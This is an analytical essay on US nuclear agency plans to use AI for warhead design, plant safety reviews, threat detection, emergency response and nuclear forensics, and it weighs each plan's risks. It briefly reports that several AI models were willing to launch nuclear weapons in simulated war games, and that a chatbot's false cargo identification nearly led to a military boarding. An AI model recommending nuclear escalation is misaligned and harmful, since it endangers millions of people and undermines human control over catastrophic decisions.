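The enterprise twin and the Certification Environment are no longer named. The components entry instead lists specific jobs for AI, which would turn requirements into simulation settings, divide shapes into the small cells that simulations need, choose informative tests, and sort the results so that experts see the most important ones. These jobs are a sensible place to start because they are tedious and people can check most of them. Sorting results is riskier, because an expert may never look at a result that the software ranked as unimportant.

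The entry also identifies large metal castings and forgings as a major bottleneck. AI could help design castings that are easier to make, but it can't make up for a lack of foundries.

The promise of "months" is much more ambitious than NNSA's other plans. In 2025 the agency set up a Rapid Capabilities Team to develop new weapons faster than its usual programs. The team aims to cut the time to field a new weapon from 10 years to between three and five, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Rapid Capabilities*. Williams told Congress that the team would demonstrate new systems within two years and deliver usable ones within another two. Months may be realistic for some components, but the department also applies the figure to whole systems and offers no evidence for it.

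The NNSA entry has the clearest statement about human judgment. It describes AI tools that would assist with design and production "while keeping weapon professionals responsible for high-consequence technical judgment." This is a stronger commitment than a promise that people will monitor the software. However, the department doesn't define "high-consequence," and a change that looks routine, such as altering a hole by 0.03 mm, could cause a bolt to loosen in flight. "Responsible" is also ambiguous. It could mean that engineers make the decisions, or only that they are accountable for decisions they had little time to review.

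### AI and the decision to launch

No challenge on either list proposes giving AI control over the launch of nuclear weapons. The closest wording is in the emergency response entries, where the department wants to embed AI in "critical decision loops." Those entries cover assessing and responding to nuclear threats. The AI's output could influence a president deciding whether to retaliate, so a mistake could be extremely dangerous even with a person in charge.

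Williams (2026), in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, distinguished using AI to design and build warheads from the decision to use them, which he said was "reserved for the President alone." He acknowledged reports that several AI models had been unsettlingly willing to launch nuclear weapons in simulated war games.

Herbert Lin's scale runs from stupid uses of AI to benign ones. In Scientific American, Sarah Scoles, not Lin, placed the design and production challenge "closer to the scarier end", which changed the scale from measuring how stupid a use of AI is to measuring how frightening it is. A plan can be frightening because it produces nuclear weapons sooner, without being a stupid use of AI.

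The challenge covers uses of AI that Lin's own measure would rate differently. Using AI to check that two sites have the same drawing is almost as harmless as using it to correct grammar. Using a surrogate model instead of a physical test to certify a new warhead would be much closer to foolish, particularly if the design was very different from those in the training data.

### The argument over faster modernization

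NNSA's case for speed begins with Russia and China. Williams told Congress that the United States faces two nuclear rivals of nearly equal strength for the first time. He said Russia was developing "exotic, destabilizing weapons" and that China could have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 and had repeatedly refused to join talks. In a speech, Williams (2026) warned that "the prize for second place is subjugation or annihilation" and argued that showing competence in production deters enemies by itself.

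One argument for faster production is that a country able to replace a faulty warhead quickly needs fewer spares, so it could keep a smaller stockpile. Faster production would also shorten the time that a known defect stays in service.

Williams wrote that, besides replacements, NNSA wants to devise "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those already in its plans. In *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, Liang (2026) found hints of three novel designs in the fiscal 2027 budget request, including what is probably a bomb for destroying bunkers. The request would raise spending on rapid and advanced capabilities from $305 million to $499 million.

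Williams rejects the comparison with the Cold War, saying the United States is in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China rather than an arms race. He says rivals will see less point in building novel weapons if America can quickly respond with its own.

This argument has a serious weakness. If the ability to build new weapons quickly discouraged rivals from doing the same, Russian and Chinese advances should discourage the United States, but Williams cites them as reasons to go faster. Officials in Moscow and Beijing could easily reason the same way about American progress. They also can't see inside classified programs, so they may plan for more weapons than NNSA intends to make.

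Some critics of this approach support modernization. McGinnis-Welsh, a US Air Force major, argues in *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority-Brinkmanship Theory* for a modern and balanced American nuclear force, but also warns that the country tends to develop technology without a coherent strategy, which could restart an arms race it can't sustain. The February challenge is open to this criticism because the department explains how AI could produce weapons faster but not which weapons the country needs or how many would be enough.

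John Tierney, a former member of Congress, attributes the new arms race to domestic politics, regional conflicts, distrust between countries and parochial interests in his foreword to the Stimson Center's *Gambling on Armageddon*. AI isn't the root cause, and faster design tools would leave all of these causes in place while giving governments more options to act on them.

For now, construction limits how much AI can speed up weapon production. GAO found that eight of the 12 major NNSA construction projects without approved budgets and schedules were on hold, in redesign, facing design problems or being assessed for the effects of those problems on costs and schedules. With better software, engineers could finish designs years before a plant was ready to build the weapons. Rivals might still respond to the announced plans, and the United States would then face a larger threat before it had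 any of the new weapons.

The arms-race objection is much weaker for finding a bad drawing early or replacing an aging part on time, which give other countries little reason to build more weapons, than for designing new kinds of warheads in months, which could give them a strong reason. NNSA could get most of the practical benefits by using the tools first on warheads that Congress has already funded and by requiring a separate justification for each novel weapon, however cheap it becomes to design.

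## Automating safety reviews at nuclear weapons plants

Before a plant can handle plutonium or assemble warheads, NNSA has to approve an analysis of what could go wrong there. New parts and equipment often require changes to that analysis, which take time. In the February challenge "Streamlining Production, Removing Red Tape, and Ensuring Safety in the Nuclear Enterprise," the Department of Energy proposes using AI to draft much of the paperwork and cut planning and documentation time by more than half. The department calls its current policies "mostly well-intended" but thinks they no longer suit the urgency of NNSA's work.

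### How a plant gets approval to operate

The safety basis of a nuclear facility is the approved analysis of its hazards, together with the controls it must have in order to operate. The contractor that runs the site writes it, and federal staff at NNSA's local field office approve it. For a new process at a plutonium facility, the work usually goes like this:

1. Engineers add up the radioactive material in the building, which determines how detailed the analysis must be.
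2. Engineers, operators and safety specialists list possible accidents, such as fires, spills, earthquakes and accidental chain reactions.
3. They estimate how likely each accident is and how much radiation workers and neighbors would receive if no controls worked.
4. They choose controls, such as a ventilation filter or a limit on the amount of metal in a glovebox. The most important ones become binding operating limits.
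5. The field office questions the analysis and can approve it, reject it or add conditions.
6. Before work starts, reviewers check that the equipment, procedures and training match the documents.

In the third step, engineers commonly estimate the release from an accident by multiplying five numbers:

S = M × D × A × R × L

M is the amount of material present, D is the fraction the accident damages, A is the fraction of the damaged material that becomes airborne, R is the fraction of airborne particles small enough to inhale, and L is the fraction that escapes from the building. If a fire burned all of 1,000 grams of plutonium, with A at 0.0005, R at 0.5 and L at 0.1, the release would be 0.025 grams. Software can easily check this arithmetic, but checking that the list of accidents is complete is much harder.

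Contractors do a similar analysis at Pantex, where workers handle high explosives next to plutonium. There they must also consider dropped parts, lightning, static electricity and faulty electrical testers. A building with explosives but no nuclear material comes under explosives safety rules instead.

The contractor screens changes to a facility by asking whether they could make a known accident more likely or more serious, create a new kind of accident, or reduce a safety margin. If any answer is yes, NNSA has to approve the change. Otherwise, the contractor can go ahead without NNSA approval. A wrong "no" is particularly dangerous because federal reviewers may never see the change.

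### The Safety Board

The contractor's safety staff check an analysis before the field office does, and the department's Office of Enterprise Assessments carries out separate reviews. The main check from outside the department is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. According to Sosson's *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), Congress created the Board in 1988 because of growing concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public. The Board has resident inspectors at five sites.

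The Board can investigate, require reports from the department and send formal recommendations to the energy secretary, but it can't fine a contractor or stop work. The secretary must reply to recommendations but can reject them. For example, the department rejected the Board's 2019 recommendation on the safety of the tritium facilities at Savannah River. The Board asked for annual progress reports instead. In an April letter to the secretary, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) complained that the latest report had not arrived.

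The Board should have five members but has only one. It lost its quorum of three in early 2025 (Shetty, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, 2025). Patricia Lee has been the only member since October 2025, and her term ends in October 2027 (Nuclear News, *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*, 2025). The Spokesman-Review reported that the Board could no longer issue formal recommendations by January 2026 if nobody filled the empty seats. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), written for a November briefing, said that the White House had still not nominated enough members.

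The Board's technical staff continue to work. Before the previous chair left, he gave senior officials some of his powers, including the power to require reports, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 40*.

But they are getting less information. In March 2026, Sosson and another senior official instructed the department's field offices not to give the Board draft safety standards, and to refer to headquarters any request that might exceed the Board's authority. They argued that the Board is purely advisory and that the law excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from its work. The Board replied that the same law entitles it to any weapons information it needs, and that in 2020 Congress confirmed its access to drafts. The Board seems to have the better argument, since the law requires "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the Board considers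 necessary.

In its July report to Congress, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) called its access problems the worst in its history and listed eight explicit denials in six months. Two bear directly on safety bases:

- NNSA blacked out parts of the schedule for safety basis work in Nevada.
- NNSA withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from the safety basis rule at Pantex.

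The Board also had to abandon a review of the electrical testers at Pantex, where stray current could reach a nuclear explosive. In November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) described the restrictions in Nevada, which also cover operational databases.

### What the AI would do

The department's proposal begins with a digital collection of safety rules that records where each document came from. Language models and AI agents would use it to draft hazard analyses and work plans, and the agents would set up and run many simulations on their own. Other software would test the results. The department also wants to connect these tools to each plant's operating data and keep a log of every search, analysis and decision.

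Suppose a plant wants to replace a furnace. The software could find every rule and operating limit that mentions the old furnace, draft the new analysis with a source for each statement, and simulate fires with different amounts of metal in the room. An engineer would then review the draft. Finding all the affected documents is probably the most useful part, because safety bases are long and a change in one document can easily contradict another.

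The tests would need to cover several kinds of error. Software can check that a rule exists, that the model quoted it correctly and that the numbers add up, but these checks don't show that the draft includes every hazard. A better test would give the model descriptions of old facilities and check whether it finds hazards that engineers discovered later. As with warhead parts, the model would have to pass hundreds of these tests in a row to show that it rarely misses a serious hazard.

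### Half of what?

The department expects to cut planning and documentation time "by over 50%," but it doesn't say in the challenge how long this work takes now, which documents it would count, or whether it would include the time experts spend checking AI drafts.

Using AI to write safety analyses faster saves less time overall if checking them takes longer. For example, an analysis might take engineers 100 hours to write and 40 hours to check. If AI cut the writing to 10 hours but the checking grew to 80, the writing would be ten times faster, but the total would fall by only about 36%, from 140 hours to 90.

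The effect on production would be smaller still. If a change takes 40 weeks and 12 of those go to planning and documents, halving the 12 would save 15% of the total time. The plant would still have to install equipment, train workers and wait for federal reviewers.

### A missing fire

An invented example shows how a mistake could get through. Workers at a plutonium plant usually machine a part in a glovebox full of argon, where the metal can't burn. That glovebox is busy, so managers want to use another one, which contains air. Machining produces fine plutonium chips that can catch fire in air without a spark.

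The language model finds the approved analysis for the old glovebox and copies its conclusion that a metal fire is not credible into an otherwise excellent draft.

| Check | Would it catch the mistake? |
|---|---|
| Software looks for an approved source behind each statement | No, because the statement comes from an approved analysis |
| Software looks for every hazard on a standard list | No, because the draft has an entry for fire |
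| Software compares the draft with equipment records | Yes, if the records show that the glovebox contains air |
| Engineers and operators visit the glovebox with the draft | Probably, because the operators know which gas is inside |
| The contractor screens the change | Only if someone considers fire again instead of relying on the draft |
| The NNSA field office reviews the change | Perhaps, but only if the screening sends it there |
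| A Safety Board inspector sees the work | Perhaps, though the inspector can't order it to stop |
| Investigators read the audit log | Yes, but probably after a fire |

The two checks most likely to work both use information about the actual glovebox. The others depend mostly on documents, which contain the mistake.

Adding reviewers helps less if they all start from the same draft. If three reviewers each independently miss a hazard 20% of the time, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. But if one mistake in ten is convincing enough to fool all of them, the figure rises to about 11%. The plant could reduce this risk by having operators list the hazards before they see the AI's draft.

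A glovebox fire broke out at the Los Alamos plutonium facility in June 2026. The Board counted it as the fourth preventable glovebox fire since 2023, according to Horwath (2026) in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*. Federal officials said most of the facility's gloveboxes lacked the automatic fire suppression they were supposed to have. The current system also misses problems, so a fair trial would compare AI drafts with the ones people write today.

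### Tri-Valley CAREs' objections

Tri-Valley CAREs, the watchdog group near Livermore, has three main objections to this use of AI. The table pairs each with the department's closest promise in the February challenge.

| Objection | What the group fears | The department's stated safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Worker safety | AI could miss a hazard, use outdated records or sound too certain, leaving workers with the wrong protection | Tests of AI output, rules with a known source, and "expert oversight" |
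| Pressure to work faster | Managers could schedule more work than a site's staff, training, maintenance and waste handling can support | Faster reviews "while maintaining rigorous safety standards" |
| Public access to records | Decisions could depend on classified data, private software and model outputs that outsiders can't examine | A "fully auditable record," with strict access controls |

The safeguards for worker safety are the most specific. If the department builds them well, they could catch many of the errors the group describes, including outdated rules. Their main weakness is that a genuine old analysis can still be wrong for the new job, as the missing fire shows.

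The department has a much weaker answer to the objection about pace, because a promise to maintain standards doesn't limit how much work a plant takes on. Paperwork sometimes slows a plant down unintentionally, and managers who remove that delay may discover they have too few radiation technicians or nowhere to put the waste. The AI could include these limits in its work plans, but only if someone measures them and gives them priority over the schedule.

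The promised record would help auditors inside the department, but the challenge doesn't commit the department to sharing it with the Safety Board or with people who live near a plant. The public is also getting less information from the Board, which has stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports and other technical documents while it works with the department on a review of sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.

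Tri-Valley CAREs wants clear standards for when AI can be used, independent testing, a record of uncertainty, and someone to hold accountable when a recommendation is wrong. It doesn't ask for a ban, and the department could adopt most of these measures without giving up the project.

### How well AI drafts safety documents

In the February challenge, the department doesn't cite a trial of AI-drafted safety analyses, an error rate, or a draft that a field office has approved. The closest civilian work is on reactor licensing, where Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a project in July 2025 to generate safety reports for people to check. The announcement shows that developers think the task is feasible, but it doesn't measure accuracy.

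The heads of the weapons laboratories have favored a more cautious approach than the one in the February challenge. At a conference in January 2026, they expressed interest in AI-enabled analysis where hazards are low enough, according to Tri-Valley CAREs' *DOE Moving Forward with Project Velocity*. It would be sensible to begin this way, because a plant could compare AI and human drafts for an office renovation or a chemical storeroom before trying the software on plutonium work.

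A single accuracy figure wouldn't be enough to judge the results. An AI that gets 99% of entries right would make two mistakes, on average, in an analysis with 200 entries. Wrong room numbers would be a nuisance, but leaving out a possible accident could get someone killed. A useful trial would report omissions separately and count how many of them the human reviewers caught.

Results from civilian reactors would also be an imperfect guide. Developers can train and test licensing software on many public documents, but weapons plants have fewer comparable buildings, and many of their records are classified.

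### Changing the rules

The department is also trying to speed up reviews by changing its rules. In 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered wider use of a "tailored, graded approach" to worker safety for construction subcontractors, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Acts to Remove Red Tape, Accelerate Mission Execution*. That August, NNSA set up a team to improve pit production, whose assignment included reducing safety basis requirements. The Board has asked for a memo from the secretary about dropping the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable," but the department had not provided it by July 2026.

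In May 2026 the department issued a rule to make several of its regulations expire on a schedule unless officials renew them. Tri-Valley CAREs objected that whistleblower protections or rules on nuclear accidents could disappear because someone missed a deadline.

The largest effort is Project Velocity, a review of roughly 80 internal orders. Mark Davis, a deputy director at Los Alamos, said it aims to remove administrative barriers to the weapons work, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026). The department released the first changes on 13 August. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers counted 46 directives revised and four canceled, while Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) gives a total of about 58.

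The Department of Energy promised in *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) to keep strong protections for workers and the public. It also noted that Congress, GAO and the National Academies had for more than 30 years found the system needlessly complicated. Simpler rules can improve safety if people are more likely to read and follow them.

The lawmakers wrote that the changes weaken important protections and eliminate standard reporting of incidents and injuries. They asked the department's inspector general to find out what risk analysis supported the changes. In September, a bipartisan committee of the New Mexico legislature voted unanimously to send letters of protest, according to nuclear-news' *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (2026). The committee complained that the department had moved ahead without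 enough transparency or review of the technical reasons.

Rewriting the rules complicates the AI project because laboratories take time to adopt new orders, so the software would have to track which version applies at each site. If standard incident reports disappear, developers will also lose some of the best data for testing whether the AI detects real hazards.

The 50% target would also be harder to judge. Suppose a review takes 100 hours, new rules eliminate 40 of them, and AI saves another 15. The department could report a 55% reduction, although AI would account for only about a quarter of it.

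### After the July list

The July list has no separate entry for the challenge, and the department did not say why it dropped the challenge or whether the work continues. Work on some of the tools could continue under the new entry on experiments, design and production. NNSA's contractors could also buy or build drafting software without a Genesis challenge, and the public might not hear about it until a plant asked NNSA to approve the result.

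## Detecting, tracing and responding to nuclear threats

The remaining three NNSA challenges concern nuclear material and weapons that the United States doesn't control. They follow the stages of an incident, from detecting a secret weapons program or smuggled shipment, to responding to an emergency, to tracing where the material came from. For each, the Department of Energy wants AI to combine more data than people can read and give an answer sooner. A wrong answer could lead troops to board the wrong ship or lead to a missile strike on the wrong country.

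### Spotting a secret program

Much of the equipment for making a nuclear weapon also has peaceful uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, and factories use powerful vacuum pumps for many purposes. Analysts therefore look for combinations of clues, each weak by itself, that together justify a closer look. For example, a company with no obvious need for vacuum pumps might order hundreds of them, a satellite might photograph a new building with an oversized power line, and engineers who used to publish research might stop.

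The Department of Energy argued in its February list that people can't keep up with this data by hand, especially as more countries build nuclear power stations. It wants foundation models that combine satellite images, sensor readings, public sources and government data to detect anomalies in nearly real time. Knowledge graphs, which are databases of relationships between things, would help the software connect a pump to an enrichment plant. AI agents would then give analysts a package of evidence with a confidence score.

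Some AI tools for detecting nuclear threats already exist. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes how the organization preparing to enforce the test ban treaty uses machine learning to tell nuclear explosions from earthquakes. Intelligence agencies also use pattern recognition to look for illegal purchases in trade, financial and shipping records.

Secret weapons programs are harder to detect than earthquakes because there are fewer examples to learn from and governments hide their work. The same paper cites this secrecy as a reason why automatic detection remains difficult. It also warns that widely available software can help a country skip tests that others might observe. AI could therefore remove some of the evidence that the department's AI would look for.

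### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when real cases are rare. In an invented example, software screens a million shipments a year, 100 of which carry parts for a secret weapons program. It correctly classifies 99% of the dangerous shipments and 99% of the innocent ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons parts | 99 | 1 | 100 |
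| Innocent cargo | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or just under 1%. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

where b is the share of shipments that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous shipments that the software flags, and f is the share of innocent shipments that it flags by mistake. Here b is 0.0001, s is 0.99 and f is 0.01.

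The software would still be useful. Analysts would have about 10,000 shipments to examine instead of a million, and they would miss only one of the 100 dangerous ones. It would do harm if someone read "99% accurate" as a 99% chance that a flagged ship carries weapons parts. The correct confidence score for a typical alarm would be about 1%.

A second check helps a lot if it uses different evidence. If inspectors run the flagged shipments through another test that is also 99% accurate, about 98 real cases and 100 false ones remain, so roughly half of the alarms are real. But if both tests rely on the same shipping documents, a misleading document could cause the same error in both.

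Constant monitoring adds to the problem. Software that checks 1,000 buildings every day, with a 1% chance of a false alarm per building check, would produce about 3,650 false alarms a year.

The department would also have trouble measuring its software's accuracy. As with tests of warhead parts, it would need about 300 successes in a row to show that the software misses fewer than 1% of real cases. The world has discovered far fewer secret weapons programs than that. According to the July list, the department plans to add data from research testbeds, where scientists can presumably stage suspicious activity. This would give developers more examples, but staged activity may be easier to recognize than activity a government is trying to hide.

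### The Chinese ship

A false US intelligence report nearly led to a military operation in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, as described in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), nuclear-news' repost of a CNN investigation.

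Shortly before the operation, officials looked into where the report came from. An analyst at special operations command had written it with the help of a chatbot, and the chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo.

The chatbot was not part of Genesis, and a specialized system with better data might have avoided the mistake. But the case is a good test of the department's plan for "analyst-ready evidence packages." The report had passed from an analyst to the people planning the operation, and apparently it looked so finished that nobody checked the cargo until late. A useful package would show the reader the original shipping record or image, state what else the cargo might be, and identify the parts a model wrote. People did stop the operation, which is a point in favor of human review, but they almost acted too late.

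### The Nuclear Emergency Support Team

If detection fails or an accident happens, NNSA can send its Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST). The team consists of scientists, engineers and technicians, many of whom have other jobs at the national laboratories. The government formed it in the mid-1970s, after someone threatened to blow up Boston with a nuclear bomb unless paid a ransom. The threat was a hoax, but it showed that the government had no organized way to search for a hidden bomb.

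NEST now searches for hidden nuclear devices, advises the FBI and the military on how to disable them, measures contamination after accidents, and checks for radiation at big public events. In 1978 it helped Canada find pieces of a Soviet satellite and its nuclear reactor, which had scattered across the north of the country. In 2011 NNSA crews used aircraft to map radiation around the damaged Fukushima power station in Japan.

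According to the department, NEST relies on people reviewing data by hand and on "static" AI models that can't adapt as new information arrives. It wants a system that keeps learning and combines three sources:

- readings from radiation detectors and environmental sensors;
- simulations, such as a forecast of where the wind will carry radioactive dust;
- intelligence reports.

If a small explosion in a city were followed by high readings at two nearby detectors, the system could compare the readings with a recent report of a stolen radioactive medical source, simulate several possible releases, and map the streets where people should stay indoors. As more readings came in, it would drop the simulations that no longer fit. Throughout, it would show officials how uncertain the map was.

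The department expects this to cut the time from detection to response "from days to hours." It doesn't say which emergencies take days now or which steps cause the delay. Better software could shorten the analysis, but it would do less to reduce the time NEST needs to fly in people and equipment. After an explosion in a city, even a few hours would be too late for some decisions, such as whether to evacuate.

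### How combined evidence can mislead

Combining sources can make a weak case look strong if the sources aren't independent. Suppose officials think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a truck contains a bomb. A radiation reading is 50 times more likely if there is a bomb than if there isn't, and an informant's tip is 20 times more likely. If the two are independent, the odds are

(1/1000) × 50 × 20 = 1

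or an even chance of a bomb. But suppose the informant had only heard about the radiation reading. The tip then adds nothing, the odds are 1 to 20, and the chance of a bomb is about 5%. People make this mistake too, but they can phone the informant. A fusion system would have to record where each report came from and recognize when two reports share a source.

Harmless radiation is also common. Patients who have recently received radioactive medicine can set off detectors, as can ceramic tiles and cat litter. The department expects its system to raise fewer false alarms, which seems plausible because software that also has data on a truck's cargo can often trace a reading to a harmless source.

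The plan for continuous learning is harder to defend. If a model changes with every new reading during an emergency, by the second day officials will be using a version that engineers haven't tested. An attacker could also feed it false readings. NNSA could reduce both risks by letting the system update its estimate of the situation during an emergency but keeping the underlying model fixed until afterward.

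### Drones and robots

In July the department added semi-autonomous drones and robots to the plan. AI agents would direct them to survey an area, collect samples and report back, which would keep people away from dangerous radiation.

Drones can also get closer to a radiation source than crewed aircraft can. Radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so a detector 10 meters away receives about 100 times as much as one 100 meters away, even without counting what the air absorbs. A slow drone near the ground could therefore find a source that a helicopter would miss.

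The department wants to send these machines into "contested areas," which suggests places where hostile forces might interfere, as well as accident sites. It doesn't explain what the "semi-autonomous" machines could do without a person's approval. Software could reasonably choose a search pattern, but entering another country's territory to collect a sample is a political decision.

### What a signature is

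After the emergency, or after police seize smuggled material, investigators want to know where it came from. The department's attribution challenge starts from the claim that "every nuclear material has a signature." A signature is a set of measurable features left by the way someone made, used and stored the material. Investigators look at several kinds of evidence:

- The proportions of different isotopes, which are forms of the same element with different masses, can show how far someone enriched uranium or what type of reactor produced plutonium.
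- Small amounts of other elements can point to a type of ore or to the equipment and chemicals at a plant.
- The size and shape of the particles can show which chemical process a plant used and how it heated the material.
- Products of radioactive decay can show when someone last purified the material.

Plutonium is a good example of the last. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. If a laboratory measures R atoms of americium-241 for every atom of plutonium-241 still left, the time since purification is roughly

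t = 14.3 × ln(1 + R) / ln 2

in years. A ratio of 1 gives 14.3 years and a ratio of 3 gives 28.6. If a suspected country had no working plutonium plant 28 years ago, investigators can probably cross it off the list. Excluding sources in this way is often easier than identifying the right one.

*Basic characterization of highly enriched uranium by gamma spectrometry* describes the first stage of an investigation as categorization, in which a laboratory determines whether a material is low-enriched uranium, highly enriched uranium, plutonium or something else, so that officials can judge the threat. More detailed measurements follow. Investigators in Australia, for example, used electron microscopes, x-rays and mass spectrometry to examine uranium that police had found in a raid.

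The department wants some of these tools to be portable. Los Alamos National Laboratory has tested a commercial instrument that uses a laser to vaporize a tiny part of a sample, then sorts the atoms by mass. The lab's scientists think a tougher version might work in the field, but they want more research before forensics teams rely on it.

### AI and pictures of particles

Most of the published AI research on this subject concerns scanning electron microscope images of particles. McDonald, Sentz and colleagues, of the University of Utah and several national laboratories, reviewed particle shape as an emerging signature that laboratories can measure within hours. One reason to try AI is that human experts describe the same particle inconsistently. In July the department made particle shape analysis one of the challenge's three focus areas.

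The best recent accuracy figure comes from *Transfer Learning Neural Networks for Nuclear Forensic Image Morphology* (Petrocelli, Lambert and colleagues, 2026). The researchers cut 1,906 images of 13 types of uranium compound into patches, and a neural network classified each image by a vote across its patches. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each compound, was 94%. Two simpler networks scored 89% and 77%.

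The choice of method matters a lot. In *Uranium chemical compound classification using sub-images and statistical machine learning*, Lambert, Borghetti and Bickley (2026) also used 1,906 images of 13 compounds, but they had software measure features similar to those human analysts describe. Their overall accuracy was 56%, but their balanced accuracy, which gives each compound equal weight, was only 39.6%, so their method did worse on the rarer compounds. Random guessing would have a balanced accuracy of about 8%.

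Both teams were identifying a compound, which is far from enough to identify the country it came from. In *Investigation of process history and phenomenology of plutonium oxides*, Hainje, Nizinski and colleagues (2022) went further, trying to work out how a sample was made. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory produced 76 batches of plutonium oxide while varying seven settings, such as temperature and the order in which they mixed the chemicals. They dropped the first 25 batches because they doubted some of the measurements, which left more than 10,000 particles.

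Their network could predict some settings with over 80% accuracy from a single particle, and it generally did significantly better with four or more. The mixing order and the form of the acid had the clearest effects on the particles, but each had only two options, so guessing would be right half the time. The team split the data by particle, training on 75% and testing on the rest, so particles from the same batch could end up in both groups. Holding back entire batches would be a harder and more realistic test, because the sample in a real investigation comes from a batch that wasn't in the training data.

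### What happens with a different microscope

*Improving robustness for model discerning synthesis process of uranium oxide* (Ly, Nizinski and colleagues, 2023) describes the kind of test that an investigation would need. The researchers used images of uranium oxides made in eight ways, taken with three microscopes. They trained a network on images from one microscope setting and tested it on images from the others. The table gives the average accuracy.

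| Images used for training | Same setting | Other settings | Other settings, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teneo microscope, first detector | 77% | 33% | 56% |
| Teneo microscope, second detector | 79% | 44% | 67% |
| Nova microscope | 83% | 37% | 54% |
| Average | 80% | 38% | 59% |

Changing the microscope or detector cut the network's accuracy by about half, even though the uranium compounds and processes were the same. In one case, the operators had chosen a poor contrast setting and the images looked hazy. The team then restored about half of the lost accuracy by changing the look of the new images and adjusting some of the network's internal settings. This method doesn't require the original training images or the correct answers for the new ones, which is useful because nuclear laboratories often can't share data. A second type of network did much worse, averaging 17% accuracy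 on unfamiliar settings and 21% after the same adaptation.

In *Model editing for distribution shifts in uranium oxide morphological analysis*, Brown, Nizinski and colleagues (2024) tested a network that was 97.9% accurate on images like its training data. Its accuracy fell on images of uranium that had spent up to 60 days in a chamber where the temperature and humidity rose and fell daily, as they might where smuggled material is stored. Adjusting a small part of the network using examples of aged material improved its accuracy, and the correction usually worked for younger samples as well.

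However, the corrections worked poorly between the 60-day samples and the others. A different scientist had taken the 60-day pictures, and the team suspected that this, rather than the uranium, explained most of the problem.

A network that is 98% accurate in one laboratory could therefore be wrong more often than right on a seized sample that another laboratory photographed. Standard microscope settings would help. In February the department proposed standard procedures and calibration for moving between the laboratory and the field.

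### Reading the debris of an explosion

A nuclear explosion may leave no intact material to photograph, so analysts collect debris and measure its gamma rays, whose energies identify particular isotopes. From these they infer the type of bomb. In July the department devoted two of its focus areas to this work, one to measuring debris in the field and the other to reconstructing the device.

Public research is at an early stage. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate from debris how much energy fission released in very small nuclear tests, those with yields below one ton of TNT. The researchers trained their models on 66 million simulated measurements. Methods based on decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, worked best. The researchers had no data from real tests, so the results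 show only that the models can interpret simulated measurements. Checking the simulation's accuracy would require real debris.

*Peak-Based Nuclide Identification in HPGe γ-Spectrometry with Machine Learning and SHAP* (Emmons, Truax et al., 2026) used machine learning to identify radioactive isotopes from gamma-ray measurements made in a working laboratory. SHAP calculates how much each input contributed to a model's answer. An analyst could use it to check whether the model had identified cesium from the gamma rays cesium emits or from a coincidental pattern in the data.

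### The missing plant

A signature identifies a source only if investigators have something to compare it with. Suppose their library covers three uranium plants. The average concentration of a certain impurity is 10 parts per million in uranium from plant A, 20 in uranium from plant B and 30 in uranium from plant C, and samples from each plant vary with a standard deviation of 1 part per million. Police seize a sample that contains 22 parts per million.

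If the software assumes that the sample must come from one of the three, it can calculate the probability of plant B as

P(B) = L(B) / (L(A) + L(B) + L(C)), with L = e^(−z²/2)

where z is the number of standard deviations between the sample and the plant's average. For plants A, B and C, z is 12, 2 and 8. Plant B is so much closer than the others that its probability comes out above 99.99%.

But only about 5% of plant B's own samples would be this far from its average. The uranium could easily come from a fourth plant that isn't in the library, and the software would still report near certainty, because it can only choose among the plants in the library. Investigators can guard against this by having the software report how well the best match fits, as well as how much better it fits than the alternatives.

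Real libraries have large gaps. Other governments have little reason to give the United States samples of their weapons material, and some material changes hands, gets mixed or is purified again. American test records can help analysts relate debris to a type of bomb, but foreign bombs may be different. In February the department said it would need shareable libraries "with ground-truth links," meaning entries linked to samples of known origin. These libraries might be the most valuable part of the challenge, since better software can't make up for missing samples.

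### From a match to retaliation

The department presents attribution mainly as a way to deter attacks. It argues that a country might help terrorists smuggle a bomb into the United States if it thought nobody would find out. In both lists, the department promises that attackers will face "decisive American retribution."

In February it also wrote that deterrence is "only possible" if the United States can threaten to retaliate and hold enemies accountable. That overstates the case for forensics, which matters when the source of a bomb isn't obvious. If a country launches a missile, radar and satellites show where it came from.

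Even a perfect match would show only which plant made the plutonium, and thieves could have stolen it decades ago. Investigators would still need intelligence, witnesses and police work to find out who used it and whether a government had helped.

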